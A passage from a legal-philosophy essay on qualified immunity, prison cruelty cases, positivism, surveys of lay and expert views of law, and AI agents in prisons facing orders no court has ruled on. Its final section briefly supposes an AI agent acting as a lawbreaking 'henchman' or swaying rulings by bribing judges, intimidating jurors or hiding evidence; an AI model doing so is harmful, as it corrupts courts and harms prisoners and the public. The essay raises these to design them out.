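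But skipping the question can leave the law unsettled for a long time. If no court decides whether a practice violates the Constitution, the right is not clearly established, so the next official who does the same thing is also immune, and the next judge can skip the question again. In *Smith v. Kind* (2025), the federal appeals judge Michael Scudder recalled the justices' warning that this could leave standards for officials "permanently in limbo". The First Amendment encyclopedia at MTSU, a Tennessee university, describes the effect on free speech cases as profound. In 2014 Levi Frasier filmed Denver police using force during an arrest, and he said that officers then surrounded him and searched his tablet for the video. In 2021 a federal appeals court held the officers immune without deciding whether people have a right to film the police. The same court recognised that right a year later,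 in a case about an incident in 2019.

### Larry Hope and the hitching post

The Supreme Court's fullest discussion of obvious cruelty is in *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002). In 1995 Larry Hope was a prisoner at Limestone prison in northern Alabama. Alabama was then the only state that chained prisoners to one another in work squads, and the only one that handcuffed them to a "hitching post" if they refused to work or disrupted a squad. The post was a metal bar about four feet off the ground. Prisoners had to stand the whole time they were cuffed to it, most of them with their hands at face level. The account that follows is Hope's, which the judges had to accept at that stage because the guards were trying to end the case without a trial.

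On 11 May 1995 Hope argued with another prisoner while working near a highway. Guards took both men back to the prison and handcuffed them to the post. They offered Hope water and a toilet break every 15 minutes, but the cuffs cut into his wrists whenever he moved his arms. A captain released Hope after two hours, having decided that the other man had started the argument.

On 7 June Hope was slow to get off the bus at the worksite, exchanged insults with a guard and wrestled with him. Four more guards subdued Hope, put him in handcuffs and leg irons and drove him back to the prison. There, guards made him take off his shirt and left him on the post for about seven hours while the sun burned his skin. They gave him water once or twice and no toilet breaks. One guard gave water to some dogs, then brought the cooler close to Hope and kicked it over.

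No appeals court with authority over Alabama had ruled on a hitching post, but two earlier rulings dealt with related treatment of prisoners. In 1974 a federal appeals court whose decisions bind Alabama condemned punishments at a Mississippi prison that included handcuffing inmates "to the fence and to cells for long periods of time". In 1987 the appeals court for Alabama allowed guards on a prison farm to withhold water from a man until he did his share of the work, but warned that withholding it later, back at the prison, might be unconstitutional. A 1993 state regulation authorised the post for men who refused to work or disrupted a squad. It required guards to keep a log and to release a prisoner who said he was ready to work, but guards often ignored these requirements. In 1994 the US Justice Department told Alabama that it was improperly using the post to punish trivial offences, and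 Alabama disagreed.

Hope sued three guards. The federal appeals court held that punishing him on the post violated the Eighth Amendment but that the guards were immune, because no earlier case had "materially similar" facts. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that immunity depended on whether the law in 1995 gave the guards "fair warning", which a general rule can do even when the facts are new. He thought the violation obvious because any danger had passed before Hope reached the post. Hope was already back at the prison in handcuffs and leg irons, so the pain, thirst and humiliation served only to punish him.

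Stevens was more cautious about whether obvious cruelty is enough on its own to defeat immunity. He wrote only that it "arguably" gave fair warning, and he also relied on the two earlier decisions, the regulation and the Justice Department's report. He thought the guards' readiness to ignore the regulation's safeguards suggested that they knew they were doing wrong.

Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, objected that Hope had accused these three guards of much less than the majority described. Two of them had nothing to do with the events of 7 June, and Hope accused the third only of attaching him to the bar that day, not of taking his shirt or withholding water. In seven earlier cases, federal trial judges in Alabama had ruled for guards who chained prisoners to a bar, a fence or a light pole. In one of those cases, the prisoner said he had spent eight hours on the bar in temperatures of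 up to 95 degrees Fahrenheit without food, water or a toilet. Thomas asked how small-town guards could have found obvious what these judges had missed. He added that the regulation allowed them to use the bar, that nobody had shown they knew of the Justice Department's report, and that the 1974 decision did not specify how long "long periods" were.

The majority answered that some of the earlier prisoners could leave the bar by agreeing to work, that others had received water and toilet breaks, and that trial judges' opinions could not outweigh the appeals court's decisions. That is a good answer about which sources were binding, but a weaker one about what a guard would have believed. Still, Thomas accepted that some acts violate the Constitution so obviously that a victim doesn't need a similar precedent. He and Stevens disagreed about whether two hours on the bar, or merely attaching a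 man to it, was that obvious a violation.

### Cruelty without a precedent

Eighteen years later, in *Taylor v. Riojas* (2020), the Supreme Court relied more directly on obvious cruelty. Trent Taylor, a Texas prisoner, said that guards had kept him in two filthy cells for six days in September 2013. Faeces covered the first cell almost from floor to ceiling and filled the tap, and Taylor did not eat or drink for nearly four days because he feared contamination. The second cell was frigidly cold and had no bunk, and its only toilet was a clogged drain. Guards had left him without clothes, and he slept in sewage. One guard said he hoped Taylor would freeze.

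The appeals court found a violation but held the guards immune, because no decision had clearly established that six days was too long. The Supreme Court had also written in 1978 that a filthy cell "might be tolerable for a few days". In an unsigned opinion, the Court reversed, holding that no reasonable guard could have thought such conditions constitutional. It cited *Hope* to show that obvious cruelty can be enough to warn officials that their conduct is unlawful, but it named no earlier case with similar facts. Alito agreed with the result but thought the Court should not have taken the case, because the appeals court's finding would warn guards in future. Thomas dissented without giving reasons.

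A few months later, the justices set aside a judgment against another Texas prisoner, Prince McCoy, and ordered the appeals court to reconsider it in light of Taylor's case. According to Prison Legal News, the appeals court had found that a guard violated the Eighth Amendment by pepper-spraying McCoy for no reason, but that no precedent had established that this was forbidden.

But obvious cruelty has not reliably defeated immunity since then. In November 2017 Antonio Smith was 50 days into a hunger strike at a Wisconsin prison and refused to walk to a medical check. A captain who knew that Smith had asthma pepper-sprayed him through the cell window. Officers then put him naked into a cell with no bedding, where a vent blew in air as cold as the air outside. The temperature fell to 25 degrees Fahrenheit overnight. In the early hours an officer offered him a smock if he agreed to future medical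 checks, and he refused. He spent 23 hours in the cell.

Scudder chose to answer the first question, writing that this would "clarify" the law and "establish future constitutional boundaries". He concluded that a jury could find the cold cell cruel and unusual. But he held the officers immune because the court's earlier decisions involved cold that was more extreme or lasted much longer, and because he did not think the violation was obvious. Judge David Hamilton, dissenting, replied that the answer followed from "elementary notions of human decency and dignity" and did not depend on the exact temperature or number of hours. He added that US law and international treaties recognise deliberate exposure to extreme cold as a form of torture.

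In June 2026 the justices declined to hear Smith's appeal. This left the officers immune, though declining an appeal does not endorse the decision below. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented with two colleagues in *Smith v. Kind* (2026), writing that precedent and "basic human decency" put the matter beyond debate. She also complained that the Court readily corrects judges who wrongly deny immunity but not those who wrongly grant it.

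She had in mind the Supreme Court's *Zorn v. Linton* (2026), decided three months earlier. Shela Linton joined a sit-in at the Vermont capitol in 2015, and a police sergeant bent her wrist behind her back to make her stand up. The majority held him immune because no earlier decision had condemned a routine wristlock on a protester after a warning. It said that courts generally need a precedent with similar facts that defines the right with a "high degree of specificity". In a footnote, the majority left open whether a federal appeals court's decision can clearly establish a right at all, although the justices in *Hope* had relied on two such decisions.

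The wristlock case concerned the Fourth Amendment, and the opinion did not mention Taylor, so in principle obvious cruelty is still enough to defeat immunity. But a prisoner needs judges who agree that the cruelty is obvious, and they often don't. Jewish World Review describes a similar disagreement over a journalist whom police in Laredo, Texas, arrested for asking an official for information. A panel of appeals judges found the arrest "obviously" unconstitutional, but the full court then held the police immune.

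### Fair warning before a conviction

Criminal courts in one respect insist on clearer notice than civil courts do, as one might expect when a conviction can mean prison. In March 1960 two black students, Simon Bouie and Talmadge Neal, sat down in the whites-only restaurant section of a drugstore in Columbia, South Carolina. There was no sign barring them from the section. They refused the manager's request to leave, and police arrested them. South Carolina's trespass statute forbade entering someone's land after the owner had given notice not to. In late 1961 the state's highest court read it for the first time as also covering people who stay after being told to leave, and upheld the students' convictions on that reading.

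In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), the US Supreme Court reversed the convictions. It reasoned that because a legislature may not make conduct criminal after the event, a court may not do so through an unforeseeable reading of a statute. This prevents the unfairness that Dworkin feared from judges who make law. It also explains why American courts apply a new constitutional rule that helps a defendant to every case still on appeal, but may not apply an unforeseeable new reading of a criminal statute that hurts him.

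Officials can also be prosecuted under a federal law, dating from the years after the Civil War, that makes it a crime for them to wilfully deprive people of constitutional rights. The law refers to the Constitution in general terms, so a conviction could depend on words as broad as "due process". In 1945 the Supreme Court considered the case of Claude Screws, a Georgia sheriff who had beaten a black prisoner, Robert Hall, to death. Four justices concluded that the law was not too vague if it covered only wilful violations of rights that the constitutional text or court decisions had already "made specific".

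David Lanier, the defendant in *United States v. Lanier* (1997), was a Tennessee judge who had sexually assaulted women in his chambers, including a mother whose custody case he controlled. A jury convicted him and he received 25 years. An appeals court threw out the convictions because the Supreme Court had never recognised the right in question in a "fundamentally similar" case. It thought criminal law required much more notice than qualified immunity does. The justices unanimously disagreed, holding that the two standards are the same and that qualified immunity gives officials in civil cases the kind of protection that defendants have long had against vague criminal laws. A prosecutor still has a harder task than a prisoner who sues, because he must also prove that the official acted wilfully, and prove the whole case beyond reasonable doubt.

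Justice David Souter borrowed an example from a lower court to show that notice does not always require a similar earlier case. Nobody had ever sued welfare officials for selling foster children into slavery, but officials who did so would not be immune. The example is easier than Hope's case because the Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery by name. An official can see that the ban applies without making a moral judgment, while a guard guided only by the word "cruel" may have to make one.

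### Who pays for a new right

Some scholars think courts recognise more rights because officials rarely have to pay for violating new ones. John Jeffries of the University of Virginia argued in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1999 that limits on damages make constitutional change easier "by reducing the costs of innovation" (quoted in Dorf on Law's *Can Justices Invoke Their Own Incentives?*). A judge who thinks a common prison practice is cruel can order prisons to stop it. But if the same ruling also bankrupted every guard who had followed the practice in good faith, or obliged states to cover their debts, she might find reasons to think the practice acceptable. On this argument, immunity leaves past prisoners without damages but helps future prisoners by making courts more willing to recognise their rights.

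The argument is psychologically plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the rights that judges would have refused to recognise. Michael Dorf, the law professor who writes the blog, notes that judges could hardly make the argument themselves, since they would have to admit narrowing their view of what the Constitution requires to avoid results they dislike. *Pearson* also weakens the argument, because it lets judges dismiss a claim without saying whether a right exists, so they need not recognise the right even when officials would owe no damages.

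The more serious objection is that victims go uncompensated. The Supreme Court has conceded that a suit for damages may be the "only realistic avenue" for enforcing the Constitution against officials who abuse their power. An order to stop using the hitching post would not have compensated Hope for the seven hours he had already spent on it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that supported Smith's appeal, points out that immunity kept him from putting his case to a jury, although every judge on the panel thought he had a viable claim. Officials also don't usually need protection from financial ruin. The legal scholar Joanna Schwartz found in 2014 that officers in 44 large police jurisdictions had personally paid about 0.02 per cent of the money that plaintiffs won in civil rights cases.

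Cities, unlike their employees, have no qualified immunity. In April 1972 the city of Independence, Missouri, dismissed its police chief, George Owen, amid public accusations and without a hearing. Ten weeks later the Supreme Court first made clear that due process entitles public employees in his position to a hearing to clear their names. In *Owen v. City of Independence* (1980), the justices held by five to four that the city had no immunity, even though it could not have known of the right. They thought it fairer for taxpayers to bear the loss than for people whose "rights, albeit newly recognized, have been violated". The only thing preventing courts from treating prison guards' employers the same way is that they read the 1871 statute as excluding states.

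### What the two questions presuppose

The test for qualified immunity looks like good evidence that conduct can be unlawful before a court says so. The first question is whether the official violated a right, and the second is whether that right was clearly established at the time. A judge can answer yes to the first and no to the second. Stevens's opinion in *Danforth* similarly separates right from remedy. An inclusive positivist can say that the first immunity question concerns what the law was and the second concerns what officials could reasonably have known about it.

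An exclusive positivist can read both questions differently. On this reading, a judge who answers the first question makes a rule and applies it to the past, while the answer to the second shows what the law was when the official acted. When Scudder wrote that a jury could find a violation in 2017, he was making law in 2025, which fits his remark about establishing future boundaries. A judge may have reason to make a ruling retroactive even when the officers cannot be held liable, because American federal courts may only decide disputes between parties. A judge who wants to make a rule for the future therefore has to attach it to something that has already happened.

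The reading of the second question is less convincing. In the FBI agent's case, the law on searching homes without a warrant was settled before the search, but the agent could still be immune if he had made a reasonable mistake about how it applied. Clearly established law is therefore only part of the law that existed at the time. An exclusive positivist can accept this and say that judges protect officials both where there was no law and where a reasonable person could misapply the law. But then a finding that a right was not clearly established does not show that there was no law.

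*Taylor* is harder for the exclusive positivist to explain. No precedent had settled whether six days in a sewage-filled cell was too long, and the justices' only remark on it favoured the guards. Yet the Court held that any reasonable officer would have known that the conditions were unconstitutional. If the guards could know this in 2013, it seems that the Constitution already forbade what they did. The positivist's best reply is that earlier decisions had made it unlawful to ignore a serious risk to a prisoner's health, and a guard can see that sewage is dangerous without reasoning about morality. That reply covers Taylor's cell and probably Smith's. It works less well for Hope, because Stevens's reasons included taunting and humiliation, and a guard needs some moral sense to recognise that these are degrading. Endicott's compromise, on which a moral word can settle the plainest cases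 by itself, fits these decisions better than Raz's own theory does.

*Owen* is awkward for the exclusive positivist for another reason. On this view, the city had no legal duty in April 1972 to give its police chief a hearing, but it had to pay him for breaching a duty that the justices created in June. Dworkin's objection to retroactive duties therefore applies fully. The majority instead said that the city had violated a right that courts had only recently recognised.

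Other cases are harder to fit with the inclusive positivist's reading. If judges cared about what officials could reasonably know, Frasier's case should have gone the other way, because Denver had trained its officers that people may film the police. The appeals court held the training irrelevant because only judicial decisions can clearly establish a right. The majority in the Vermont case similarly wanted a decision that an officer could have read beforehand. In such cases, judges treat a constitutional duty as something that rulings create, at least where an official's own money is at stake. An inclusive positivist can answer that Powell chose an objective test to avoid trials about what officials had in mind, and that precedent is a convenient but rough substitute for what they could have known. That seems right about *Harlow*, but it doesn't explain why courts should ignore proof of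 good training.

*Bouie* also supports the exclusive positivist less than it seems to. The justices treated a surprising judicial reading of a statute like new legislation, but they did so because the students had no warning. That would be a good reason to reverse the convictions even if the state court had found the statute's true meaning. Both camps can accept the principle the case shows, that people should not go to prison for breaking a law they could not have known about.

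The practice *Pearson* permits is harder for the exclusive positivist to accept. Suppose that guards in one state regularly leave prisoners naked in cold cells, and that judges, to save time, keep dismissing the prisoners' suits because no precedent covers them. If the law is unsettled until a court rules, the guards could do this for decades without acting unlawfully, only because judges prefer not to decide whether the treatment is unlawful. An inclusive positivist can say that each prisoner was punished unlawfully and that the courts failed to say so.

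## What lawyers and lay people believe about law and morality

Both positivist camps can explain most of what courts do about old violations, so it is natural to ask the people involved what they think the law is. Researchers have begun asking professors, philosophers and members of the public similar questions. Philosophers disagree about whether the answers matter.

Waluchow and Kramer look to legal practice for evidence. Coleman denies that practice can settle the dispute between inclusive and exclusive positivism, although Himma notes that Coleman concedes the inclusive account explains practice more clearly. For Coleman, the issue is whether a theory that allows moral tests for law is coherent, which no opinion poll could show. He is right about the general thesis, which concerns possible legal systems. But whether Louisiana broke the law in 1970 also depends on which tests American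 officials actually use, and that is a question of fact. Himma warns that legal philosophers sometimes do "armchair sociology" without noticing, and he calls his own claims about officials hypotheses.

Hart's tests for law depend on officials, so judges' beliefs, unlike the public's, are evidence of what the law is. But a judge's opinions about legal theory are weaker evidence than how she decides cases, because she can follow a rule and still describe it wrongly, as a native speaker can with grammar.

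The public's beliefs matter because legal philosophers appeal to them. Flanagan (2023) observes in *The burning armchair* that legal philosophers have always made claims about the ordinary concept of law. Raz, for example, rejected natural law theory, the view that law is moral by its nature, partly because it "fails to explain correctly our ordinary concept of law". Hart and Tony Honoré treated "the plain man's notions of causation" as relevant to the law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence*. Someone should check such claims about what ordinary people think, and Tobia (2023) argues in *Methodology and innovation in jurisprudence* that empirical methods can do so. A philosopher whose theory conflicts with the results can still defend it, but must explain why most people misunderstand a familiar institution.

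### Law professors and philosophers

*What Do Law Professors Believe About Law and the Legal Academy?* (Martínez and Tobia 2023) is the largest survey of American legal opinion on these questions. In the summer of 2021, Martínez and Tobia emailed 3,246 professors at fifty highly ranked law schools, and 555 took part. Another 112 people took part through a public link. About 500 answered the questions on legal theory, rating each possible answer separately on a scale from "reject" to "accept".

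In Martínez and Tobia's survey, 74 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards positivism as the best description of the nature of law, and 21 per cent natural law. Martínez and Tobia did not define the terms, because longer explanations seemed to create new ambiguities in their trials. They also did not distinguish between inclusive and exclusive positivism, so the 74 per cent include people who would disagree about Montgomery.

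Their question about "hard cases" in constitutional law is more relevant. Only 11 per cent of the professors thought that such cases always have a unique right answer, so Dworkin was right to call his view unpopular. Another 68 per cent thought that there is always indeterminacy. Montgomery's claim would have been a hard case in 1970, so on the face of it, two-thirds of these professors should say that the law on it was unsettled. But some may have meant only that lawyers can't agree on the answer, which doesn't rule out there being one. Others may define a hard case as one that the law doesn't settle, which makes their answer true by definition. The professors may also have been thinking of disputes that have no clear moral answer, and Kramer would agree with them about those.

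Three-quarters thought that appellate judges should sometimes use moral reasoning to decide a case. Both kinds of positivist can accept this, since they disagree only about whether a judge who does so is applying law or making it.

The professors' answers on the death penalty are more revealing, although Martínez and Tobia do not discuss them in this connection. Martínez and Tobia asked the professors whether capital punishment is ever morally permissible anywhere in the United States, and whether it is ever legally permissible there. About 75 per cent said or leaned towards saying that it is never morally permissible, and 38 per cent that it is never legally permissible, even though the Supreme Court had by then allowed executions for 45 years. So more than a third of these experts apparently believed that a practice can be unlawful while the highest court permits it. If, as Himma argues,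 the Court's decisions establish the law even when they are wrong, these professors were mistaken about American law. Some of them may have answered as though asked what the law should be. Still, many professors kept the moral and legal questions apart, since at least a third of the group called executions legally permissible without calling them morally permissible.

The survey also bears on when Montgomery's sentence became unlawful. Seventy per cent of the professors favoured "living constitutionalism", the view that the Constitution's meaning can develop, and 17 per cent favoured originalism, which ties it to the original meaning. Professors who think the meaning of "cruel" develops can put the date somewhere between 1969 and 2012.

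We can learn little about officials from these figures. Only about one in six of the professors who received an email replied. About three-quarters of the participants described themselves as at least somewhat liberal, while originalism is much more popular among conservatives. Professors train lawyers and sometimes influence judges, but courts decide what counts as law.

Philosophers are more evenly divided than law professors. The 2020 PhilPapers survey, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, covered professional philosophers in North America, Europe and Australasia. According to Emad Atiq's review for Jotwell, 621 answered the question about law. About 40 per cent accepted or leaned towards legal positivism, 45 per cent favoured non-positivism, and 16 per cent gave another answer. Atiq concludes that there is no leading view. Both this survey and the law professors' survey group the two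 kinds of positivist together, so neither shows how many respondents think that a cruel punishment is unlawful before a court rules.

Labels may also be a poor guide to what people would say about a case. *Most Americans don't actually understand the judicial philosophies they endorse* (Dolan 2026) describes recent research on the general public, in which many Americans said they preferred a particular judicial philosophy but most struggled to apply it consistently to legal issues. Law professors surely do better, but the finding is a reason to ask people about cases instead of theories.

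### A wicked statute in Figuria

*The Folk Concept of Law* (Flanagan and Hannikainen 2020) reports experiments with students at Maynooth University in Ireland who had not studied legal philosophy. In the first, 218 students read about Figuria, an imaginary country whose constitution gives an elected assembly unlimited power to legislate and does not mention individual rights. The assembly passes a statute that restricts marriage to couples of the same race because its members believe in white supremacy. The students rated two statements from 1 to 7: that there is a sense in which the statute is law, and that, when you think about what it really means to be a law, the statute is not truly one.

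A positivist of either kind would expect people to say that the statute is law, since nothing in Figuria's constitution requires statutes to be just. But the students were divided about whether it was law even in some sense (average rating 4.16), and they leaned slightly towards saying that it was not truly law (average 4.50).

In the second experiment, another 172 students rated wicked statutes, such as one ordering the sterilisation of people with below-average IQs, and harmless ones, such as one requiring drivers to take a theory test. Average agreement that the statute was "not truly a law" was 4.74 for the wicked statutes and 3.74 for the harmless ones. Wickedness clearly made a difference, but 3.74 is close to the middle of the scale, so the students were only weakly inclined to say that a harmless statute was truly law. The wording prompts people to think about what a law "really"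 is, which probably encourages doubt about any statute.

Flanagan and Hannikainen sorted the students in both experiments by their answers about the wicked statutes:

| View of the wicked statute | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Law, without qualification | 26% |
| Law in one sense, but not truly law | 30% |
| Not law in any sense | 35% |
| No consistent view | 10% |

They conclude that 64 per cent rejected the positivist view, and that positivists now have to explain why so many people are wrong. This seems too strong, because agreeing or disagreeing with two statements produces four possible combinations, and people who answered at random would reject positivism about half the time. Atiq concludes more cautiously that ordinary intuition clearly supports neither positivism nor its rivals.

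Atiq also asks whether the students judged the statute by Figuria's constitution or by their own. The worry is serious in Ireland, where courts hold that a statute contrary to the constitution was never law. A student who knew this might have called a racist marriage law "not truly a law" because an Irish judge would say so. That answer would reflect the Irish constitution, and both kinds of positivist could accept it as a report of what Irish officials do. The students may instead have only wanted to condemn the statute. To test this, Flanagan and Hannikainen gave half of the first group a separate chance to say that it was immoral, but this did not make them more willing to call it law.

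In a third experiment, 300 people recruited online, half from the political left and half from the right, judged statutes on divisive subjects such as assisted suicide and prostitution. Most (57 per cent) treated these statutes as law without qualification, so people do not refuse to call something law merely because they oppose it. Their doubts arise when a law is gravely unjust. This matters for Montgomery because in 1970 many people would have thought his sentence harsh but not monstrous.

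### Conduct that nobody has banned

These experiments concern statutes that legislators had passed. Montgomery's case raises the reverse question of whether conduct can be unlawful when no official has ever said so. Flanagan and de Almeida's *Lawful, but Not Really* (2024) came closest to testing this. Its 390 online participants read about conduct in Figuria that the assembly had either recently stopped banning or never banned. In one story, sexist attitudes are widespread, the assembly has never outlawed sexual violence by a man against his wife, and men can admit to it without fear of prosecution. Other participants read about harmless conduct, such as driving on a licence more than a year old.

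Participants then chose whether the conduct was lawful in Figuria, not lawful, or clearly lawful in one sense but ultimately "not lawful at all". They called the harmless conduct simply lawful 84 per cent of the time and the immoral conduct 55 per cent. They gave the mixed answer 10 per cent of the time for harmless conduct and 36 per cent for immoral conduct. It made no significant difference whether the assembly had lifted a ban or had never imposed one.

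Flanagan and de Almeida think that many people use "law" in two senses, as they use "scientist". Someone who runs experiments for a living but isn't curious about the results is a scientist in one sense but not a true one, while a curious amateur may be a true scientist without the job. They suggest that a moral principle nobody has enacted can likewise be true law. They trace this idea to Cicero and note that modern philosophers, including most defenders of natural law, have dismissed it. Their results support it only for some people. Each participant judged three stories, and of those who read about immoral conduct, 41 per cent called it simply lawful every time. Only 23 per cent said every time that it was lawful in one sense but not in another, and about a third changed their answer from story to story.

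The mixed answer may also reflect something other than morality. In a further experiment with 299 people, some read about statutes with technical defects, such as one that set a minimum speed of 40 miles per hour and a maximum of 35 for the same road. Their most common answer was the mixed one, that the statute was law in one sense but not really law. Flanagan and de Almeida take this as evidence that people build procedural morality into the concept of law. A simpler explanation is that people say "not really a law" of any law that badly fails to serve its purpose, as they might say that a chair with two legs is not really a chair.

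These results don't show whether people would consider Montgomery's sentence unlawful. Flanagan and de Almeida deliberately left individual rights out of Figuria's constitution, so that even an inclusive positivist would have to call the conduct lawful. Their experiment therefore can't distinguish inclusive from exclusive positivism. It does suggest how people might react to a constitution that contains a moral clause. People who think wicked conduct is unlawful in some deep sense even without such a clause would presumably also think so where the constitution forbids cruelty. Some of those who called the conduct lawful in Figuria might change their minds if its constitution forbade it in general terms.

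Related research on rules supports the same conclusion. Flanagan and de Almeida asked people in experiments about conduct that defeated a rule's purpose without breaking its words. Participants thought it violated the rule in a deep sense, though not in a superficial one. A cruel punishment that no court has yet recognised as cruel is an easier case, because it violates the Eighth Amendment's words as well as its purpose. But participants were judging whether someone had broken a rule, not whether the rule was law before a court interpreted it.

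### The question that researchers have not asked

None of these studies tests whether people think conduct that violates a moral clause is unlawful before the first ruling, or whether they think judges who give such a ruling find the law or make it. Research on judges has addressed other questions. *Explaining the Sources of Judges' Legal Conceptions in the Mexican Judiciary* (Aguiar-Aguilar and Torres Ortega 2022) examines how judges form positivist and "post-positivist" conceptions of law. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (Holste and Spamann 2025) reviews experiments on how judges decide cases and finds that lay people mostly behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks. Results from students in Maynooth are therefore weak evidence of what judges believe.

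A suitable test would present a hypothetical case to serving judges, government lawyers, prison officials and, for comparison, members of the public. Suppose that a constitution forbids cruel punishments, and that in 2015 guards leave a prisoner naked in a freezing cell for a week, as the prison's regulations allow. No court has yet considered the practice. Half of the participants learn that the highest court held it cruel in 2025, and the others learn that no court ever ruled on it. All participants then say whether the guards acted unlawfully in 2015, with "there was no legal answer" as one of the options. Separate questions would cover whether the regulation was valid, whether the guards should pay damages and whether the prisoner should get a remedy, so that participants don't use "unlawful" to mean one of those things.

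The version without a ruling matters most. If participants call the treatment unlawful only when they learn of the 2025 decision, they may be applying a new rule to the past, as exclusive positivists think judges do. If they also call it unlawful without a ruling, that explanation fails. Another version could replace the ban on cruelty with a limit of three days in an unheated cell. Participants who call a breach of the limit unlawful without a ruling, but not a breach of the ban on cruelty, would be drawing the exclusive positivist's distinction between moral and non-moral tests. The cases should also range from obvious to debatable cruelty, because under Endicott's compromise only the obvious cases are unlawful before a court rules.

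Judges might also be evenly split on when a cruel punishment becomes unlawful. On Hart's account, a rule of recognition exists only where officials share a practice, so an even split would suggest that American law has no settled answer.

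## What a law-following AI should do before a court has ruled

A judge who has no settled view about when a cruel punishment becomes unlawful can wait until a case requires an answer, but people who build AI agents for prisons have to decide beforehand what the agents will do with an order that no court has considered. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions.

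In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes work, above all in government, should refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means. They contrast these "law-following AIs" with "AI henchmen", which serve whoever instructs them and break the law whenever that is advantageous. They don't demand perfect obedience to every law, and they would let an agent take some legal risk, but they count constitutional law among the most important laws.

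*Law-Following AI* (2025) illustrates the danger with a prison warden who forges a doctor's note so that the pharmacy withholds a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under section 1983. If an AI agent running the prison had sent the same false instruction, he would probably get nothing, because the agent is not a "person" whom the statute lets him sue, the state is immune, and the staff who withheld the medicine acted in good faith. The agent's design therefore has to prevent the violations that fear of a lawsuit deters human officials from committing.

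The law in that example is clear because the US Supreme Court held in 1976 that deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs violates the Eighth Amendment. O'Keefe and his colleagues leave open how an agent should judge legality when the law is unclear, but they consider two answers.

### Its own reading or a court's

An agent could rely on its own reading of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that this could lead it to "radically unorthodox legal conclusions", and that readily acting on them would threaten the stability of the legal order. For example, it might decide that all imprisonment is cruel and stop locking cells. It might also find the law genuinely indeterminate, as exclusive positivists expect a moral clause to be before the first ruling.

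The other answer is that the agent should predict what a court would decide and act on that prediction. This ties its conduct to the human institution that settles legal disputes, and American officials give judges' interpretations of the law special weight even when no judgment binds them. But many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court, so nobody can check a prediction about them against a decision. Prison cases raise a similar problem, because judges can dismiss a suit on grounds of immunity without deciding whether the treatment was cruel.

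A capable agent might also be able to influence the ruling it is predicting by bribing a judge, intimidating jurors, hiding evidence, committing perjury or persuading the president to issue a pardon. Any of these might save its principal from punishment, but none would make the original conduct lawful, so O'Keefe and his colleagues want the agent's forecast to leave them out.

They compare this with what federal judges do in disputes between citizens of different states. Since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), federal courts have had to apply state law in these cases. If the state's own decisions don't settle the point, the judge makes an "*Erie* guess" about how the state's highest court would rule. It would be improper for the judge to base that guess on knowledge that the court's swing justice takes bribes.

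The comparison deals well with corruption, but honest influences on a justice are harder. A justice's sympathy for prisoners isn't corrupt, and knowing about it helps predict rulings. But if an agent's forecast changes when that justice retires, the agent will treat confinement in the same cell as forbidden one week and permitted the next, although nobody has enacted or decided anything. Federal judges making an *Erie* guess normally work from the state court's past reasoning, not the justices' biographies. An agent could do the same, though its forecasts would be somewhat less accurate.

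In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes called a legal duty "nothing but a prediction" that a person who acts in a certain way will suffer for it by judgment of a court. He advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it like a "bad man" who cares only about the material consequences. An AI henchman treats the law in much the same way. It forecasts how the state might act against its principal and goes ahead if the expected gain is greater than the expected penalty.

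A law-following AI can use the bad man's method of predicting how courts will rule, but it uses the forecast differently. The bad man weighs the likely penalty against the profit, while a law-following agent treats a likely ruling against the conduct as a reason not to act, even if nobody would ever enforce it. The proposal compares this with Hart's "internal point of view", the attitude of people who accept a rule and use it to guide and criticise conduct. It argues that designers can make an agent behave as if it had this attitude, whether or not it has mental states.

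Prediction is also a poor general theory of law, because a judge who asks what the Constitution forbids can't find out by forecasting her own decision. O'Keefe and his colleagues mention the theoretical criticism but add that people may still be justified in using predictions when they must act under legal uncertainty. That seems right for a prison administrator, who isn't a judge and whose decisions a court can review. O'Keefe has also remarked that law-following AI would make it plain that we already need a stance on how law evolves, especially on predicted changes. Judges already face this problem when they think a higher court's precedent is bad law but nobody has overruled it.

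### Sixty days without another person

Suppose a state prison uses an AI agent to assign cells and plan the staff's work. The warden asks it to schedule sixty days of confinement for a man who spat at a guard. Machines will deliver his meals and monitor his health, so he will not see or hear another person in that time. Prison regulations allow this but don't require it. No court has ruled on confinement without any human contact, and no earlier decision or custom clearly covers it.

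The agent estimates a 60 per cent chance that the highest court with authority would hold the confinement cruel and unusual if it decided the question. It separately judges whether the confinement is cruel. It might be almost certain that the confinement is cruel but expect the court to allow it, or think it harsh but not cruel and expect the court to condemn it.

What the agent does depends on its instructions and, in some cases, on the theory of law behind them:

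| Instruction | If inclusive positivism is right | If exclusive positivism is right |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse what is unlawful now | Refuses if it judges the confinement cruel, and otherwise schedules it | Schedules it, unless the clause gives prison officials a duty to weigh cruelty |
| Follow the predicted ruling | Refuses | Refuses |
| Refuse if there is more than a 20% chance that a court would hold it cruel | Refuses | Refuses |
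| Refuse if there is more than a 20% chance that it is unlawful now | Refuses if it sees more than a 20% chance that the confinement is cruel | Schedules it, with the same exception |

If an agent is instructed to refuse what is unlawful now, an inclusive positivist would have it judge whether the confinement is cruel. The 60 per cent forecast matters only as evidence, to the extent that judges are good at recognising cruelty. A follower of Dworkin would have the agent ask whether the best reading of past legal practice condemns the confinement. On Adams's account, the regulation is valid but the clause still forbids cruel punishments, so the agent should refuse if the confinement is cruel. Exclusive positivists think the law is unsettled, so an agent that refuses only unlawful acts would schedule the confinement even if it were certain the confinement was cruel.

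An agent instructed to follow the predicted ruling refuses whichever theory of law is correct, because a ruling against the conduct is 60 per cent likely. It refuses even if it thinks the judges would be wrong. Philosophers would disagree only about whether that ruling would recognise an existing prohibition or create a new one.

A designer who writes "refuse if the legal risk is above 20 per cent" has to specify whether this means the risk that the conduct is already unlawful or the risk that a court will rule against it, because the two can lead to opposite results. On the exclusive positivist's view, the chance that the confinement is already unlawful is zero, since everyone knows that no court has ruled, even if a ruling against it is very likely.

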